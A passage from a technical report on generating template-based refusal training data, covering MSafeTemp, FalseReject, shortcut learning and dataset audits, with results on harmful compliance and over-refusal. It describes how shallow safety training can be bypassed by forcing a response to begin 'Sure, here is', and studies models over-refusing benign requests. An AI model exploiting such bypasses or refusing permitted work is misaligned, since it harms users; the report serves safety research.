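2. It translates the text around the slots and rewords the translation twice, which gives three templates per seed and language.
3. It fills each template with five sets of harmful values.
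4. It makes benign twins by choosing harmless values.
5. For some templates in languages other than English, it makes further versions with the names of local groups, events and institutions.

For example, one request asks for a message encouraging students to join in bullying a classmate. Its template has slots for the group, the activity and the victim. A harmless version could ask for a message encouraging students to join in a surprise party for a classmate.

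OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judges the templates, translations and filled requests. In early versions, the judge sometimes described a request as harmful in its reasoning and then gave the opposite verdict. These contradictions caused most of the rejections. Neuwinger and colleagues now have the model answer a separate yes-or-no question for each criterion, and a program combines the answers.

MSafeTemp is hybrid data. Gemma writes out each request in full, because inserting the fills with a program produced bad grammar in many languages. The twins are not always exact, because in about 14% of the fills in the training languages, a neighbouring word changes form along with the fill.

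The judge also separates benign requests that a model can answer in full from those where a full answer would reveal harmful details. For example, someone locked out of their own shed has a legitimate reason to ask how to open it, but the same method would open a neighbour's shed. The training data pairs requests of this second kind with answers that help but leave out the risky details. The tests for over-refusal exclude these requests, because refusing them is not clearly wrong.

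### 1.8 million prompts from 2,500 seeds

With 44 languages, the largest possible number of harmful requests was

$$2{,}500 \times 44 \times 3 \times 5 = 1{,}650{,}000$$

After filtering, about 1.54 million remained. The set also has about 207,000 benign requests and 97,000 versions with local names. Neuwinger and colleagues set aside 500 of the seeds for testing, along with everything made from them, so no version of a test request appears in the training data.

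The fills are varied, with 71% of the harmful ones and 94% of the benign ones distinct. Translations of the same phrase count as distinct. So do different endings of the same word, but when the researchers compared only the first five letters of each word, the shares were still 64% and 90%.

The fills need variety because a model can learn to refuse only the familiar ones. In German, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 refused all five requests for an appeal to harass someone when the fills were generic, such as football fans and a referee, but it wrote the appeal when the fills named a real far-right movement and the people it targets. After training on MSafeTemp, the model refused that request too.

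For each seed and language, the set has about 14 harmful requests and only two benign ones, so a model trained on all of it could do well by refusing whenever it recognised a template. Benign requests are scarce partly because the judge rejected nearly half of the benign candidates, usually for still being unsafe. Some templates, such as "How can I get away with {activity}?", are hard to make harmless with any value. A builder should therefore check that a template can produce both harmful and benign requests before writing long lists of values for it.

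### People disagreed with many of the benign labels

Neuwinger and colleagues asked people with experience in AI safety or content moderation to check the labels in languages they spoke fluently. The reviewers gave 600 judgements across 11 languages, half on harmful requests and half on benign ones.

| Label in the dataset | Rater agreed | Rater disagreed | Unsure or skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 91.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
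| Benign | 65.3% | 19.0% | 15.7% |

Raters often objected that a softened or fictional version still sounded harmful. If they were right about even half of the benign labels they rejected, models trained on this data learn to help with some harmful requests, and the tests count some correct refusals as mistakes. The figures are rough because each language had only one or two raters, and the two Ukrainian raters agreed on only 27 of 40 requests.

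No program can settle these disagreements, as it can when the question is whether a sheet gives a run time.

### What training did to four models

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on refusals, answers to benign requests and general instruction data. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as better. The pairs came from the fine-tuned models' own output. If a model sometimes refused a harmful request and sometimes complied, they marked the refusal as better.

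The table covers models that their makers had already trained to follow instructions. Each cell gives the score before further training, after SFT and after DPO. Harmful compliance is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, and over-refusal is the percentage of benign twins that it refused. Both measures come from MSafeTemp's HarmBench track, which uses the same pipeline with 200 different seeds in 60 languages. GSM8K tests school-level maths.

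| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Apertus, 8 billion | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |

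We can check whether a model got better at telling harmful requests from their benign twins, or just refused more, by subtracting the percentage of harmful requests it helped with from the percentage of benign ones. For Olmo, the difference was 75.8 points before training, 67.3 after SFT and 77.3 after DPO, so it mostly became more cautious and was hardly better at distinguishing the requests after training. The other three models started between 74 and 80 points and ended between 92 and 93.

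It is unclear why Olmo did so much worse. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that it began with very little over-refusal, but so did Llama, whose over-refusal ended close to its starting level.

Some of the over-refusal may be less serious than it looks. In a check on Llama and the older Apertus model, most of the increase after SFT disappeared when the researchers counted only complete refusals. The other responses previously counted as refusals were mainly partial or hedged answers. The check did not include Olmo.

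Olmo shows the opposite pattern on OR-Bench, a separate set of requests that look harmful but are supposed to be harmless. Its refusals fell from 52.5% to 26.4% after SFT, then rose to 49.8% after DPO. Llama's rose from 4.6% to 35.7%, then fell to 24.8%. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of OR-Bench requests really are harmful, so a perfect model would refuse some of them. Even so, whether training makes a model refuse too much can depend on which harmless requests the test includes.

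### Lost maths ability and a missing kind of request

All four models got worse at maths, with Llama losing about 16 points after SFT. The researchers suspect the quality of the general instruction data, and one comparison supports this. When they trained the base version of the older Apertus model, which had not yet learnt to follow instructions, its GSM8K score fell only from 49.9% to 45.2%. The instruction-tuned version fell from 63.3% to 50.3%, so the new training seems to have undone much of the improvement from its makers' training. Training on the general data alone would show how much of the loss comes from the safety examples.

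Benign twins also did not remove every surface clue. Many seeds are long, elaborate requests. The short ones that asked for a task, with openings such as "Write" or "Explain", almost always led to refusals in the safety data. To correct this, the researchers added short harmless tasks, keeping sensitive words where they sounded natural. Developers can find such gaps by counting refusals by request length and opening word, as well as by template.

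### Languages absent from training

The HarmBench track includes 16 languages that were not in the training data. Neuwinger and colleagues report that the models improved almost as much in these as in the other 44. Some of the 16 are closely related to languages in the training set, as Bosnian is to Croatian and Serbian, but others, such as Basque and Georgian, are not. The models therefore seem to have learnt something that carries over between languages.

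English examples may not be enough. Before any training on MSafeTemp, the larger Olmo 3.1, with 32 billion parameters, complied with none of the 200 original English requests but with 13.7% of the translated ones.

### IBM's written policy

IBM's *Safety Refusal*, a guide to one of the company's data generators, describes a pipeline without templates. A 3-billion-parameter model writes harmful requests based on a few examples, and a program removes near-duplicates. An 8-billion-parameter safety model keeps only the requests it rates as harmful. The smaller model then writes refusals, and the safety model keeps those it rates as safe.

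The process follows a written policy that describes the harm and lists what a reply may and may not contain. For requests to break into computer systems, the reply must not include attack code or instructions for stealing data, but it may include a polite refusal and general security advice, such as changing passwords regularly. Template writers can use the same kind of list to write varied refusals, which is better than answering every harmful request with the same apology. The safety model's final check screens only for harmful content, so a polite reply unrelated to the request would probably pass.

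IBM deliberately excludes borderline requests and does not describe making harmless versions of the harmful ones. Its output contains only refusals, so anyone training a model on it would have to add harmless requests from elsewhere. IBM gives no training results, so there is no evidence of how often a model trained on this data would refuse harmless requests.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

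A customer who asks "How do I stop the Tarn 40's battery catching fire?" wants safety advice, but a model might refuse because the question mentions a fire. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides about 16,000 model-written requests of this kind, covering 44 sensitive topics.

A language model first extracted people, places, objects and ideas from harmful requests. Another model used these to write a harmless request that looked harmful, while a third judged whether it was unsafe and gave feedback for the next attempt. Requests were kept only if at least one of four other models refused them and a final model judged them harmless.

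Testing for refusals concentrates the data on mistakes that models make. A template builder can also do this by running the benign twins through the model before training and giving extra weight to those it refuses. But models also refuse harmful requests, so this filter lets through harmful requests mislabelled as benign. Zhang and colleagues had people review the 1,100 test requests, and the builder's data needs human review too.

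The training responses follow a fixed plan. They identify the safe and unsafe readings of the request, answer the safe one in detail, explain the concerns about the unsafe one, and end with a reminder to be careful. This suits an ambiguous request but would be tiresome for the question about the battery, because the customer would have to read about arson before getting any advice.

Zhang and colleagues trained base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. The table gives the percentage of harmless FalseReject test requests that received a useful answer.

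| Model | General data only | With FalseReject |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 70.1% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 66.4% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 69.6% | 98.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 65.5% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 57.4% | 98.8% |

The gains on OR-Bench were smaller. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 53.3% to 77.5%, and the 8-billion-parameter model from 44.6% to 64.7%. Neither lost maths ability compared with training on the general data alone, but the smallest model lost about two points.

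The scoring makes it hard to tell whether the models learnt to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A cautious partial answer counts as useful on harmless requests and as safe on harmful ones, so a model that used the fixed plan for everything could score 100% on both.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general reasoning examples, it responded safely to only 17.1% of requests in AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions. After they added FalseReject examples with written-out reasoning, it responded safely to all of them, although FalseReject's requests are all supposed to be harmless. This result also suggests that the model may have learnt to treat anything sensitive with the same caution.

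MSafeTemp's tests count many hedged answers to benign requests as over-refusals, so its results are not comparable with FalseReject's. A builder who wants plain answers to harmless questions and refusals of harmful ones should count full answers, hedged answers and refusals separately.

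## Why a model may learn the wording instead of the rule

The loss is low whenever the response is correct, however the model arrived at it. If a word in the question predicts a refusal as reliably as a line missing from the sheet does, the model can rely on the word and never check the sheet. Such a word is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the correct response in the training data but not in general.

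### A rule that is right 98% of the time

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 questions about lantern run times, half about the high setting and half about the low one. Most of its sheets list a run time for high but not for low.

| Question | Sheet gives the run time | Sheet does not give it |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it run on high? | 4,900 | 100 |
| How long does it run on low? | 100 | 4,900 |

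The builder wants the model to check the sheet for the run time. But a model that declines whenever the word "low" appears and answers otherwise is right on 98% of the 10,000 examples and wrong on all 200 counterexamples.

The training loss shows how little the model gains by going further. At the point where the response commits to answering or declining, a model that has learned nothing gives each option a probability of one half, for an average loss of 0.693. A model that reads only the word "low", and is 98% confident in it, has a loss of

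$$-(0.98 \ln 0.98 + 0.02 \ln 0.02) \approx 0.098$$

Using the word alone therefore removes 86% of the loss. The 200 counterexamples account for four fifths of the remaining loss, so they encourage the model to use the sheet, but the model could also reduce that loss by memorising them. With no counterexamples, both rules fit the data perfectly, so training does not favour the right one.

Testing on new fills of the same templates will not expose the problem. If the builder generates another 10,000 questions with new product names and run times, the model will score 98% again and look like a good model that makes occasional mistakes. But if the manufacturer starts printing both run times on every sheet, the model will decline every question about the low setting.

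### Clues in the passage

A minimal pair removes any clue in the question, but it can leave one in the passage. In the pair of Tarn 40 records at the start of this report, the sheet with the run time has five entries and the sheet without it has four. If every complete sheet in the training data has five entries, a model can learn to decline by counting entries instead of checking whether the run time is there.

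The fix is to delete a line unrelated to the question, such as the warranty, from the answerable sheet, so that both sheets have four entries. The difference in the number of entries is easy to miss because nobody wrote it into a template. It comes from how the program makes a question unanswerable.

### The logic-problem paradox

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied clues of this kind in logic problems generated entirely from templates. Each problem lists facts about a person called Alice (she is smart, she is cautious) and rules (if she is smart and cautious, she is sad), then asks whether some adjective applies to her. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't affect the answer. Each problem takes zero to six reasoning steps to solve.

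The researchers trained BERT-base, an early language model with about 110 million parameters, to classify each query as true or false. They also set its parameters by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps, which proves that the model is large enough to represent a correct solution. The experiment tested whether training would find one.

They generated 560,000 problems with each of two methods. In the facts-first method, a program drew facts and rules at random and then worked out which adjectives were true. In the labels-first method, it chose which adjectives were true and then drew facts and rules to match, much as a template generator chooses the category before it writes the passage. Both methods can produce any problem in the set, and the correct way to solve a problem doesn't depend on which method produced it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

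| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts first | Facts first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 95.5 |
| Facts first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Facts first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 55.2 |

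The model was nearly perfect on problems from the generator that produced its training data, but sometimes did little better than chance on problems from the other generator. Training on both kinds fixed this, but a small change to the labels-first program made the model fail again.

One clue the model used was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more adjectives provable and never fewer, so problems with many rules more often have the answer "true". The answer was "true" for 92.7% of facts-first problems with 80 rules. When the researchers balanced the labels for each number of rules up to 80, the model trained on the original data got 88.3% of the six-step problems right, down from 95.5%. Training on the balanced data raised accuracy from 57.3% to 68.1% on six-step problems from the labels-first program.

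Balancing worked, but to remove this one clue for 90% of the data, the program had to generate ten times as many problems and discard most of them. For some problems, three clues together could predict the answer with 99.1% accuracy, and balancing even one such combination would take more than 55 times as many problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove all the clues from such data.

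Product sheets are easier to balance than that conclusion suggests. Filtering is inefficient because it relies on rare counterexamples that occur by chance, whereas a sheet generator can create them deliberately. Adding one record per question, with the sheet edited so that the opposite response is correct, balances every feature of the question, including those the builder never considered. Only the features that the edit changes, such as the number of lines in the sheet, still need attention.

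The results on problems with no reasoning steps are also encouraging. These problems are close to checking whether a line is on a sheet, and the model got at least 97.3% of them right under every change of generator. With labels-first training, accuracy fell to 66.9% on problems that needed a single step. BERT-base is an old and very small model, so these figures are weak evidence of what a current model of 4 or 8 billion parameters would score. But they fit the earlier finding that lookup is much easier to teach than inference.

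### From template instructions to human ones

The logic problems had fixed wording, so they could not test whether a model can handle the way people write. In *From Templates to Natural Language*, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) trained models only on template-generated instructions, then tested them on instructions people had written for the same tasks.

Each task is to place coloured shapes on an eight-by-eight grid. The model turns an instruction into a short program that places the shapes, and a simulator checks whether the result matches the target. Boards are "regular" if they contain repeated arrangements and "simple" otherwise. A template gives each shape's row and column, but a person might write "Add a blue washer below the right side of the bridge", which requires the model to track where the bridge is and work out the square.

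Below are the percentages of boards built correctly after training on about 1,100 boards of the type in question.

| Model | Simple: template wording | Simple: human wording | Regular: template wording | Regular: human wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 100 | 19 | 62 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 100 | 45 | 61 | 23 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 100 | 45 | 61 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 100 | 69 | 59 | 13 |

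With human wording, the three small models failed on more than half of the simple boards. A builder who tested only on template wording would have concluded that the models could handle these boards reliably.

The training still helped. Before it, the small models built between 0% and 9% of the simple boards from human instructions. After Chalamalasetti and colleagues trained them on both types of board together, the models built 32%, 59% and 54%. These scores were higher than after training on simple boards alone, though the combined set was also twice as large.

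The paper attributes the poor results on regular boards to ambiguous references, since "the red one" could mean several shapes when an arrangement repeats. Human and template instructions were also much less alike for regular boards. Their median similarity in meaning, on a standard measure where identical texts score 1, was 0.98 for simple boards and 0.62 for regular ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the table shows that wording was not the only difficulty. Even with template wording, all four models built only 59% to 62% of regular boards, regardless of model size. One person who tried the task built 98% of the simple boards but 76% of the regular ones, so some instructions may have been unclear.

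The training also damaged a related skill in the smaller models. The researchers tested them on TidyBot, which asks a model to sort household objects into the right places as a person instructs. On objects in its "seen" set, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 60% to 0% after training on the boards, and CodeLlama fell from 56% to 3%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 86% to 94%. The small models may have learned to write programs for the grid whatever the request, although the researchers suggest only that they overfitted. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on product sheets will probably show similar losses on other tasks.

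### When the instruction becomes the cue

The lantern records all begin with the same system instruction. Because the instruction never changes, it cannot help a model choose between answering and declining within the training data, but the model can still learn to decline only when the instruction is present.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a case of models learning the wording instead of the rule while training models of 4 and 7 billion parameters to give fewer wrong answers. In one experiment, only half of the training prompts told the model to respond with "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed this instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

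It is tempting to conclude that the model never learned what makes a question unanswerable. But the result depends on what the training rewarded when the instruction was absent, and the paper does not state that. Its general rule for short answers is:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Matches the recorded answer exactly | 1 |
| Declines to answer | 0.1 |
| Anything else in the right format | 0 |
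| Wrong format | −0.2 |

Under this rule, a model should decline when its chance of being right is below 10%. If the rule also applied to prompts without the instruction, declining still earned more reward than answering on unanswerable questions. The model might never have learned this, because reinforcement learning strengthens only responses the model produces, and a model not told to say "I don't know" may hardly ever say it. If refusals earned nothing on the half of prompts without the instruction, the experiment taught the model to decline when told to and to answer otherwise, and the zero would be a sign that training succeeded.

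Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the training data already contains the refusals. The experiment therefore does not predict what would happen to a model fine-tuned on lantern records with the instruction in half of them and the same refusals throughout. It is still a reason not to train with the instruction in every record and then drop it in use. Wang and colleagues recommend putting an explicit instruction in the system prompt, which is easy for an operator to do. The builder should use the same instruction in training and, if the operator might change it, add some records with different wordings or no instruction.

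### The first words of a response

Part of the reason that a cue can be enough is that the decision to decline takes up very little of the response. Compare the two responses about the Tarn 40:

> The Tarn 40 runs for 9 hours on high.

> The product sheet does not give the run time of the Tarn 40 on high.

The two responses differ from the second word onwards. Once a response begins "The product", the rest of the refusal follows from the template and the question, so only the second of its 15 words depends on whether the sheet gives the run time.

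This also makes the training loss a poor guide. A model that guesses between answering and declining, but predicts every other word of the refusal perfectly, has an average loss of about 0.05 per word. A developer who sees a loss that low could easily believe that the model has learned the task.

Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that standard safety training similarly often has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a response. If someone forces the response to begin with "Sure, here is", a model trained this way is already past the point where it would have refused, and it may go on to answer.

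The depth of the effect depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses, comparing ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training pairs in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 3.3 for ordinary DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. The staged models were also harder to trick by supplying the opening words of a response.

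A model with shallow refusal training can still detect harm later in a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of responses, then examined the model's internal activity at that point. The later the marker came, the easier it was to tell harmful responses from harmless ones by that activity. The model did not use this information to refuse because its training had linked refusal to the opening of a response.

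A template builder could put the choice between answering and declining later in the response. For example, both kinds of response could start by listing what the sheet covers ("The sheet gives the weight, battery and warranty"). The model would then have to copy from the sheet before answering or declining, and a refusal would follow from a list that lacks the run time. The program can write such a list automatically, but it makes the answers rather long-winded.

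### Does refusal data teach an ability or select one?

If a model can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, refusal data may only need to teach it to refuse the harmful ones. The response-only training described earlier tests this idea. An and colleagues mixed 500 refusals of harmful requests into 1,000 ordinary responses and left out all the requests.

The table gives the average refusal rate on four sets of harmful requests. The Alpaca and Dolly datasets supplied the ordinary responses, and none of the data was generated from templates.

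| Model | Ordinary responses | Responses only, no refusals | Responses only, 500 refusals | Requests and responses, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Alpaca | 21% | 45% | 90% |
| | Dolly | 36% | 76% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Alpaca | 39% | 62% | 91% |
| | Dolly | 43% | 71% | 92% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Alpaca | 42% | 88% | 92% |
| | Dolly | 19% | 65% | 93% |

In every row, the refusals raised the rate by 23 to 46 points, although nothing in the training connected them to harmful requests. That connection must have come from what the models had learned before this training. This is good evidence that refusal data partly selects an existing ability.

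The evidence is weaker for small models. With Alpaca, the 9-billion-parameter model refused almost as often as its counterpart trained with the requests, but the 2-billion-parameter model refused only half as often as its counterpart. With a third set of ordinary responses, the smaller model refused 35% of harmful requests, compared with 69% for its counterpart.

Including the requests in training also helped this model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. After response-only training with Alpaca, it refused 14% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Ordinary training raised that to 34%, but it raised refusals of harmful requests by much more. So a small model needs good request-response pairs, because they provide much of the information about when to refuse.

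Selection would also explain why refusals learned from MSafeTemp carried over to languages missing from its training data. If a model already represents harm in much the same way in Basque and in English, it can apply a refusal learned in one language to the other. But it has no existing distinction to use for an operator's private rule, such as declining questions about discontinued products. It has only the training examples to learn from, so it is more likely to learn a cue in their wording instead of the rule.

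### Evidence that models can cope with new wordings

A small model does not always depend on the exact sentences it was trained on. *VWEN* (Nguyen, 2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to reword Vietnamese sentences, either slightly or heavily as requested, and to do five related tasks. Most of the 7,087 training examples came from existing datasets and larger language models, and some were generated by a rule-based program. Each test input also came with a wording of the instruction that was not in the training set.

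According to the paper, the unseen wordings lowered the fine-tuned models' scores by 0 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its detailed results seem to include one drop of 0.08. The main model's success at light rewording fell from 0.73 to 0.67. This drop is small, especially since the same change of wording moved the original model's scores by up to 0.09, in both directions. Nguyen concludes that the models respond to the meaning of the instruction and have not memorised a template.

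Nguyen's experiments found a much larger problem with inputs than with instructions. Some models were trained on a dataset of Vietnamese paraphrases in which only 0.2% of the inputs were questions. When asked to reword a question, these models replied with a statement 16% to 26% of the time, often answering the question instead of rewording it. Models whose training included questions did so less than 1% of the time. The original model had the same fault in 23% of cases, so the training did not cause it. More than 20,000 paraphrasing examples failed to correct it because almost none contained a question.

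Training on paraphrases alone caused another fault. When asked whether two sentences meant the same thing, these models gave an invalid answer more than 70% of the time, usually by rewording something. The original model never gave an invalid answer. The trained models had seen thousands of examples in which the correct response was always a paraphrase, so they often produced one even when asked for a yes or no.

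### When a cue is too rare to matter

A dataset can contain a strong cue without teaching a model to rely on it. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected synthetic data to strengthen a well-known shortcut in language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models tend to predict that the second sentence follows from the first when it reuses words from the first. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" reuses every word of "The lawyer thanked the judge" but does not follow from it.

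Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on human-written examples, then on up to 73,080 more that another copy of Llama 2 had written. A separate test, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which the shortcut fails.

The predicted pattern of better scores on ordinary questions and worse ones on HANS appeared clearly for only one of six starting models. In most settings, though, further training on human-written examples raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than training on synthetic ones.

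The researchers then deliberately selected a biased training set. In every example where the second sentence followed logically from the first, it used only words from the first, and in no other example did it do so. Training on this set reduced accuracy towards zero on the pairs where the shortcut fails.

Their counts help explain the difference. In the ordinary synthetic data, when the second sentence used only words from the first, it followed from the first 92% of the time, compared with 90% in the human-written data. This overlap was a strong cue, but only about 1.5% of the synthetic examples had it, so a model that relied on it would have had no help with the rest. In the biased set, every example had a second sentence whose truth given the first was determined by the same cue.

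A builder should therefore check how much of the training set contains a cue, as well as how reliably the cue predicts the response. An odd phrase in one template out of 72 probably does little harm, even if it always comes with a refusal. A word that appears in half of the questions, like "low" in the example above, is much more dangerous.

### Which lantern questions would carry over

Suppose a builder trains a model of a few billion parameters on sheets with paired questions and no obvious cue. A customer then asks "hi whats the battery life on the tarn 40", which no template contains. The model probably handles it, because it already understood such questions before this training and only has to look for one line in the sheet. The Vietnamese results suggest that a change of wording alone lowers scores by a few points.

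The model will do worse if the customer asks whether the lantern will last from nine in the evening until six in the morning. The wording is ordinary, but the model has to calculate the number of hours first, and the templates did not include that step. Both the logic problems and the grid instructions became much harder when the model had to work something out instead of looking it up. The training set needs questions that require the extra step, with both answers and refusals among the responses, because more paraphrases of the lookup questions would not help.

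The risk is even greater when a user pastes a customer review instead of a product sheet. The model may have learned to decline when no line begins with "Run time", which is correct for every generated sheet but wrong for a review that mentions the run time halfway through a paragraph. New question templates would not correct this, because the shortcut relies on the format of the passage. Inference questions already require varied prose passages, which would also help here if some of them lack the answer.

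## Checking the data and choosing the training mix

A builder can find many shortcuts before training by running a few quick checks on the finished dataset. It makes sense to check the labels first and then look for duplicates, because wrong labels and duplicate examples will distort the word counts that come later.

### Auditing the labels

Suppose someone reads 300 random examples and finds no wrong labels. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which equals 5% when

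$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If a sample of 300 labels contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. In the set of 14,400 prompts, that could mean 144 wrong labels. One error in the sample raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit applies to the whole set and is much looser for any one category. With twelve equal categories, each gets about 25 of the 300 examples, and finding no errors in 25 examples only rules out error rates above 11%.

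Errors also cluster by template, because a faulty template spoils all 200 of its examples. A random sample of 300 examples will miss, on average, one of the 72 wordings. The builder should therefore read about four examples from every template, fix the problems, regenerate the set, and only then draw the random sample. It helps to decide on the correct response before seeing the recorded one. Otherwise it is easy to approve a response that gives a plausible run time, even though the program has deleted that run time from the sheet.

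Hybrid data needs more checking. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to fill templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" and make 600 pairs of requests. One request in each pair concerned something fictional or unverifiable, and the other was unsafe. Rule-based checks removed 125 pairs, and a model judge removed another 91. The researchers then added an answerable counterpart to each remaining request, and 115 of the resulting groups failed further checks. They dropped another 56 groups because at least one of six models did not refuse or answer as intended, leaving 213 groups.

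That last filter suited a study of what happens inside models when they refuse. A training set should keep the cases that filter removed if their labels are right, because a model has most to learn from examples it gets wrong.

### Counting templates as well as strings

Tools that remove near-duplicates usually measure how many words or phrases two texts share and delete one text if the overlap is high. This can damage template data because the two halves of a minimal pair are almost identical. The tool may delete one half and leave the question with only one response.

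The same tool can miss important repetition, such as questions that differ only in the product name. "How long does the Tarn 40 run on high?" and "How long does the Brix 12 run on high?" share seven of their 11 distinct words, or about 64%. A tool that removes questions with at least 80% overlap would keep both, even though the model would see the same wording twice.

The builder should instead replace each fill with the name of its slot before counting. Both questions become "How long does the {product} run on high?", and the 14,400 prompts reduce to 72 distinct strings. If a language model has reworded the templates, this count also shows which rewordings are identical.

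The builder can then cap the number of examples from each source. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) capped training data for code models at 4,000 examples for each combination of programming language and error type, and at 50 from each code repository.

### A classifier that never sees the passage

The next check is to train a simple classifier to predict from the question alone whether the response is an answer or a refusal. Logistic regression on the words in the question is enough and takes seconds. If the correct response depends on the sheet, the classifier should do no better than always guessing the more common response. It would score 98% on the lantern questions about high and low settings, so the builder would know about the problem before starting a training run.

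This test should exclude harmful requests and other categories where the question is meant to determine the response, because the classifier would score well on them for a legitimate reason.

The builder must also keep the two halves of each minimal pair together when splitting the data into training and test questions. If they are separated, the classifier can learn the response to the training half and give it to the identical test question, where it is wrong. This pushes the score below chance and can hide a real cue. When the pairs are kept together, the classifier gets exactly one question right in each test pair, so any score above 50% on a balanced set must come from unpaired questions.

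A second classifier should take the sheet but not the question as input. It will detect clues such as the number of lines, which pairing the questions does not remove.

Low scores from both classifiers don't rule out a cue that combines the two texts. For example, a model could learn to decline whenever the main word of the question is missing from the sheet. That works for "How long does it run?" if the program has deleted the "Run time" line, but if the line is still there and a customer asks how long the lantern lasts, the model will wrongly decline. The builder can check for this cue by measuring the word overlap and giving it to a third classifier.

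### A word with a z-score of 16

The classifier gives one score for all the wording together. To find the words responsible, a builder can use a test from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021). They argue that if a task requires understanding language, no single word should reveal the correct label. Their test compares the share of each label among the examples that contain a word with the share expected if the word carried no information:

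$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples that contain the word, $\hat{p}$ is the share of them that are refusals, and $p_0$ is the expected share.

Suppose that half of all the examples are refusals, and that the word "exactly" appears in 400 questions, 360 of which lead to a refusal. Then

$$z = \frac{0.9 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 400}} = \frac{0.4}{0.025} = 16$$

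If the word "exactly" were unrelated to the response, we would expect about 200 refusals, with a standard deviation of 10. The actual number is 16 standard deviations higher. The cause is probably mundane. For example, the person who wrote the missing-line questions may have used "exactly" often.

The expected share has to match the share of refusals in the dataset. If only 30% of the examples were refusals, the same counts would give a $z$ of about 26. The cut-off also has to allow for the number of words tested. Among 2,000 words with no connection to the response, about 100 would score above 2 or below −2 by chance, so a cut-off of about 4 is more sensible.

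A word with a high score is not always a dangerous cue. A word that appears in 40,000 examples, 51% of them refusals, also has a $z$ of 4, but it is almost useless for predicting a refusal. The builder should therefore check how many examples contain the word and what share of them are refusals, as well as the score.

The formula assumes that the examples are independent, but examples generated from templates are not. All 400 uses of "exactly" might come from two templates. The score would then be poor evidence about whether the imbalance arose by chance, but the model would still train on all 400 examples and could use the cue.

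The best repair is to add 320 answerable examples that contain "exactly". The program can copy 320 of the refusals, restore the missing line to each sheet, and work out the new response. "Exactly" then appears in 720 examples, half of them refusals, which brings $z$ to 0 if refusals still make up half of the whole set. Deleting 320 refusals would also balance the word but would waste most of the examples that contain it. Replacing "exactly" with "precisely" would only move the cue to another word.

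The new examples change the counts for other words too, so the builder has to run the whole test again. The same formula works for any yes-or-no feature, such as whether the sheet has fewer than five lines.

### Does variety improve the trained model?

A dataset can pass all these checks and still be too narrow. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, propose two scores that compare a dataset with a reference set. They first convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Fidelity is high if every text in the dataset is near some text in the reference set. Diversity is high if the dataset also covers the reference set in the right proportions:

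$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa} \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}$$

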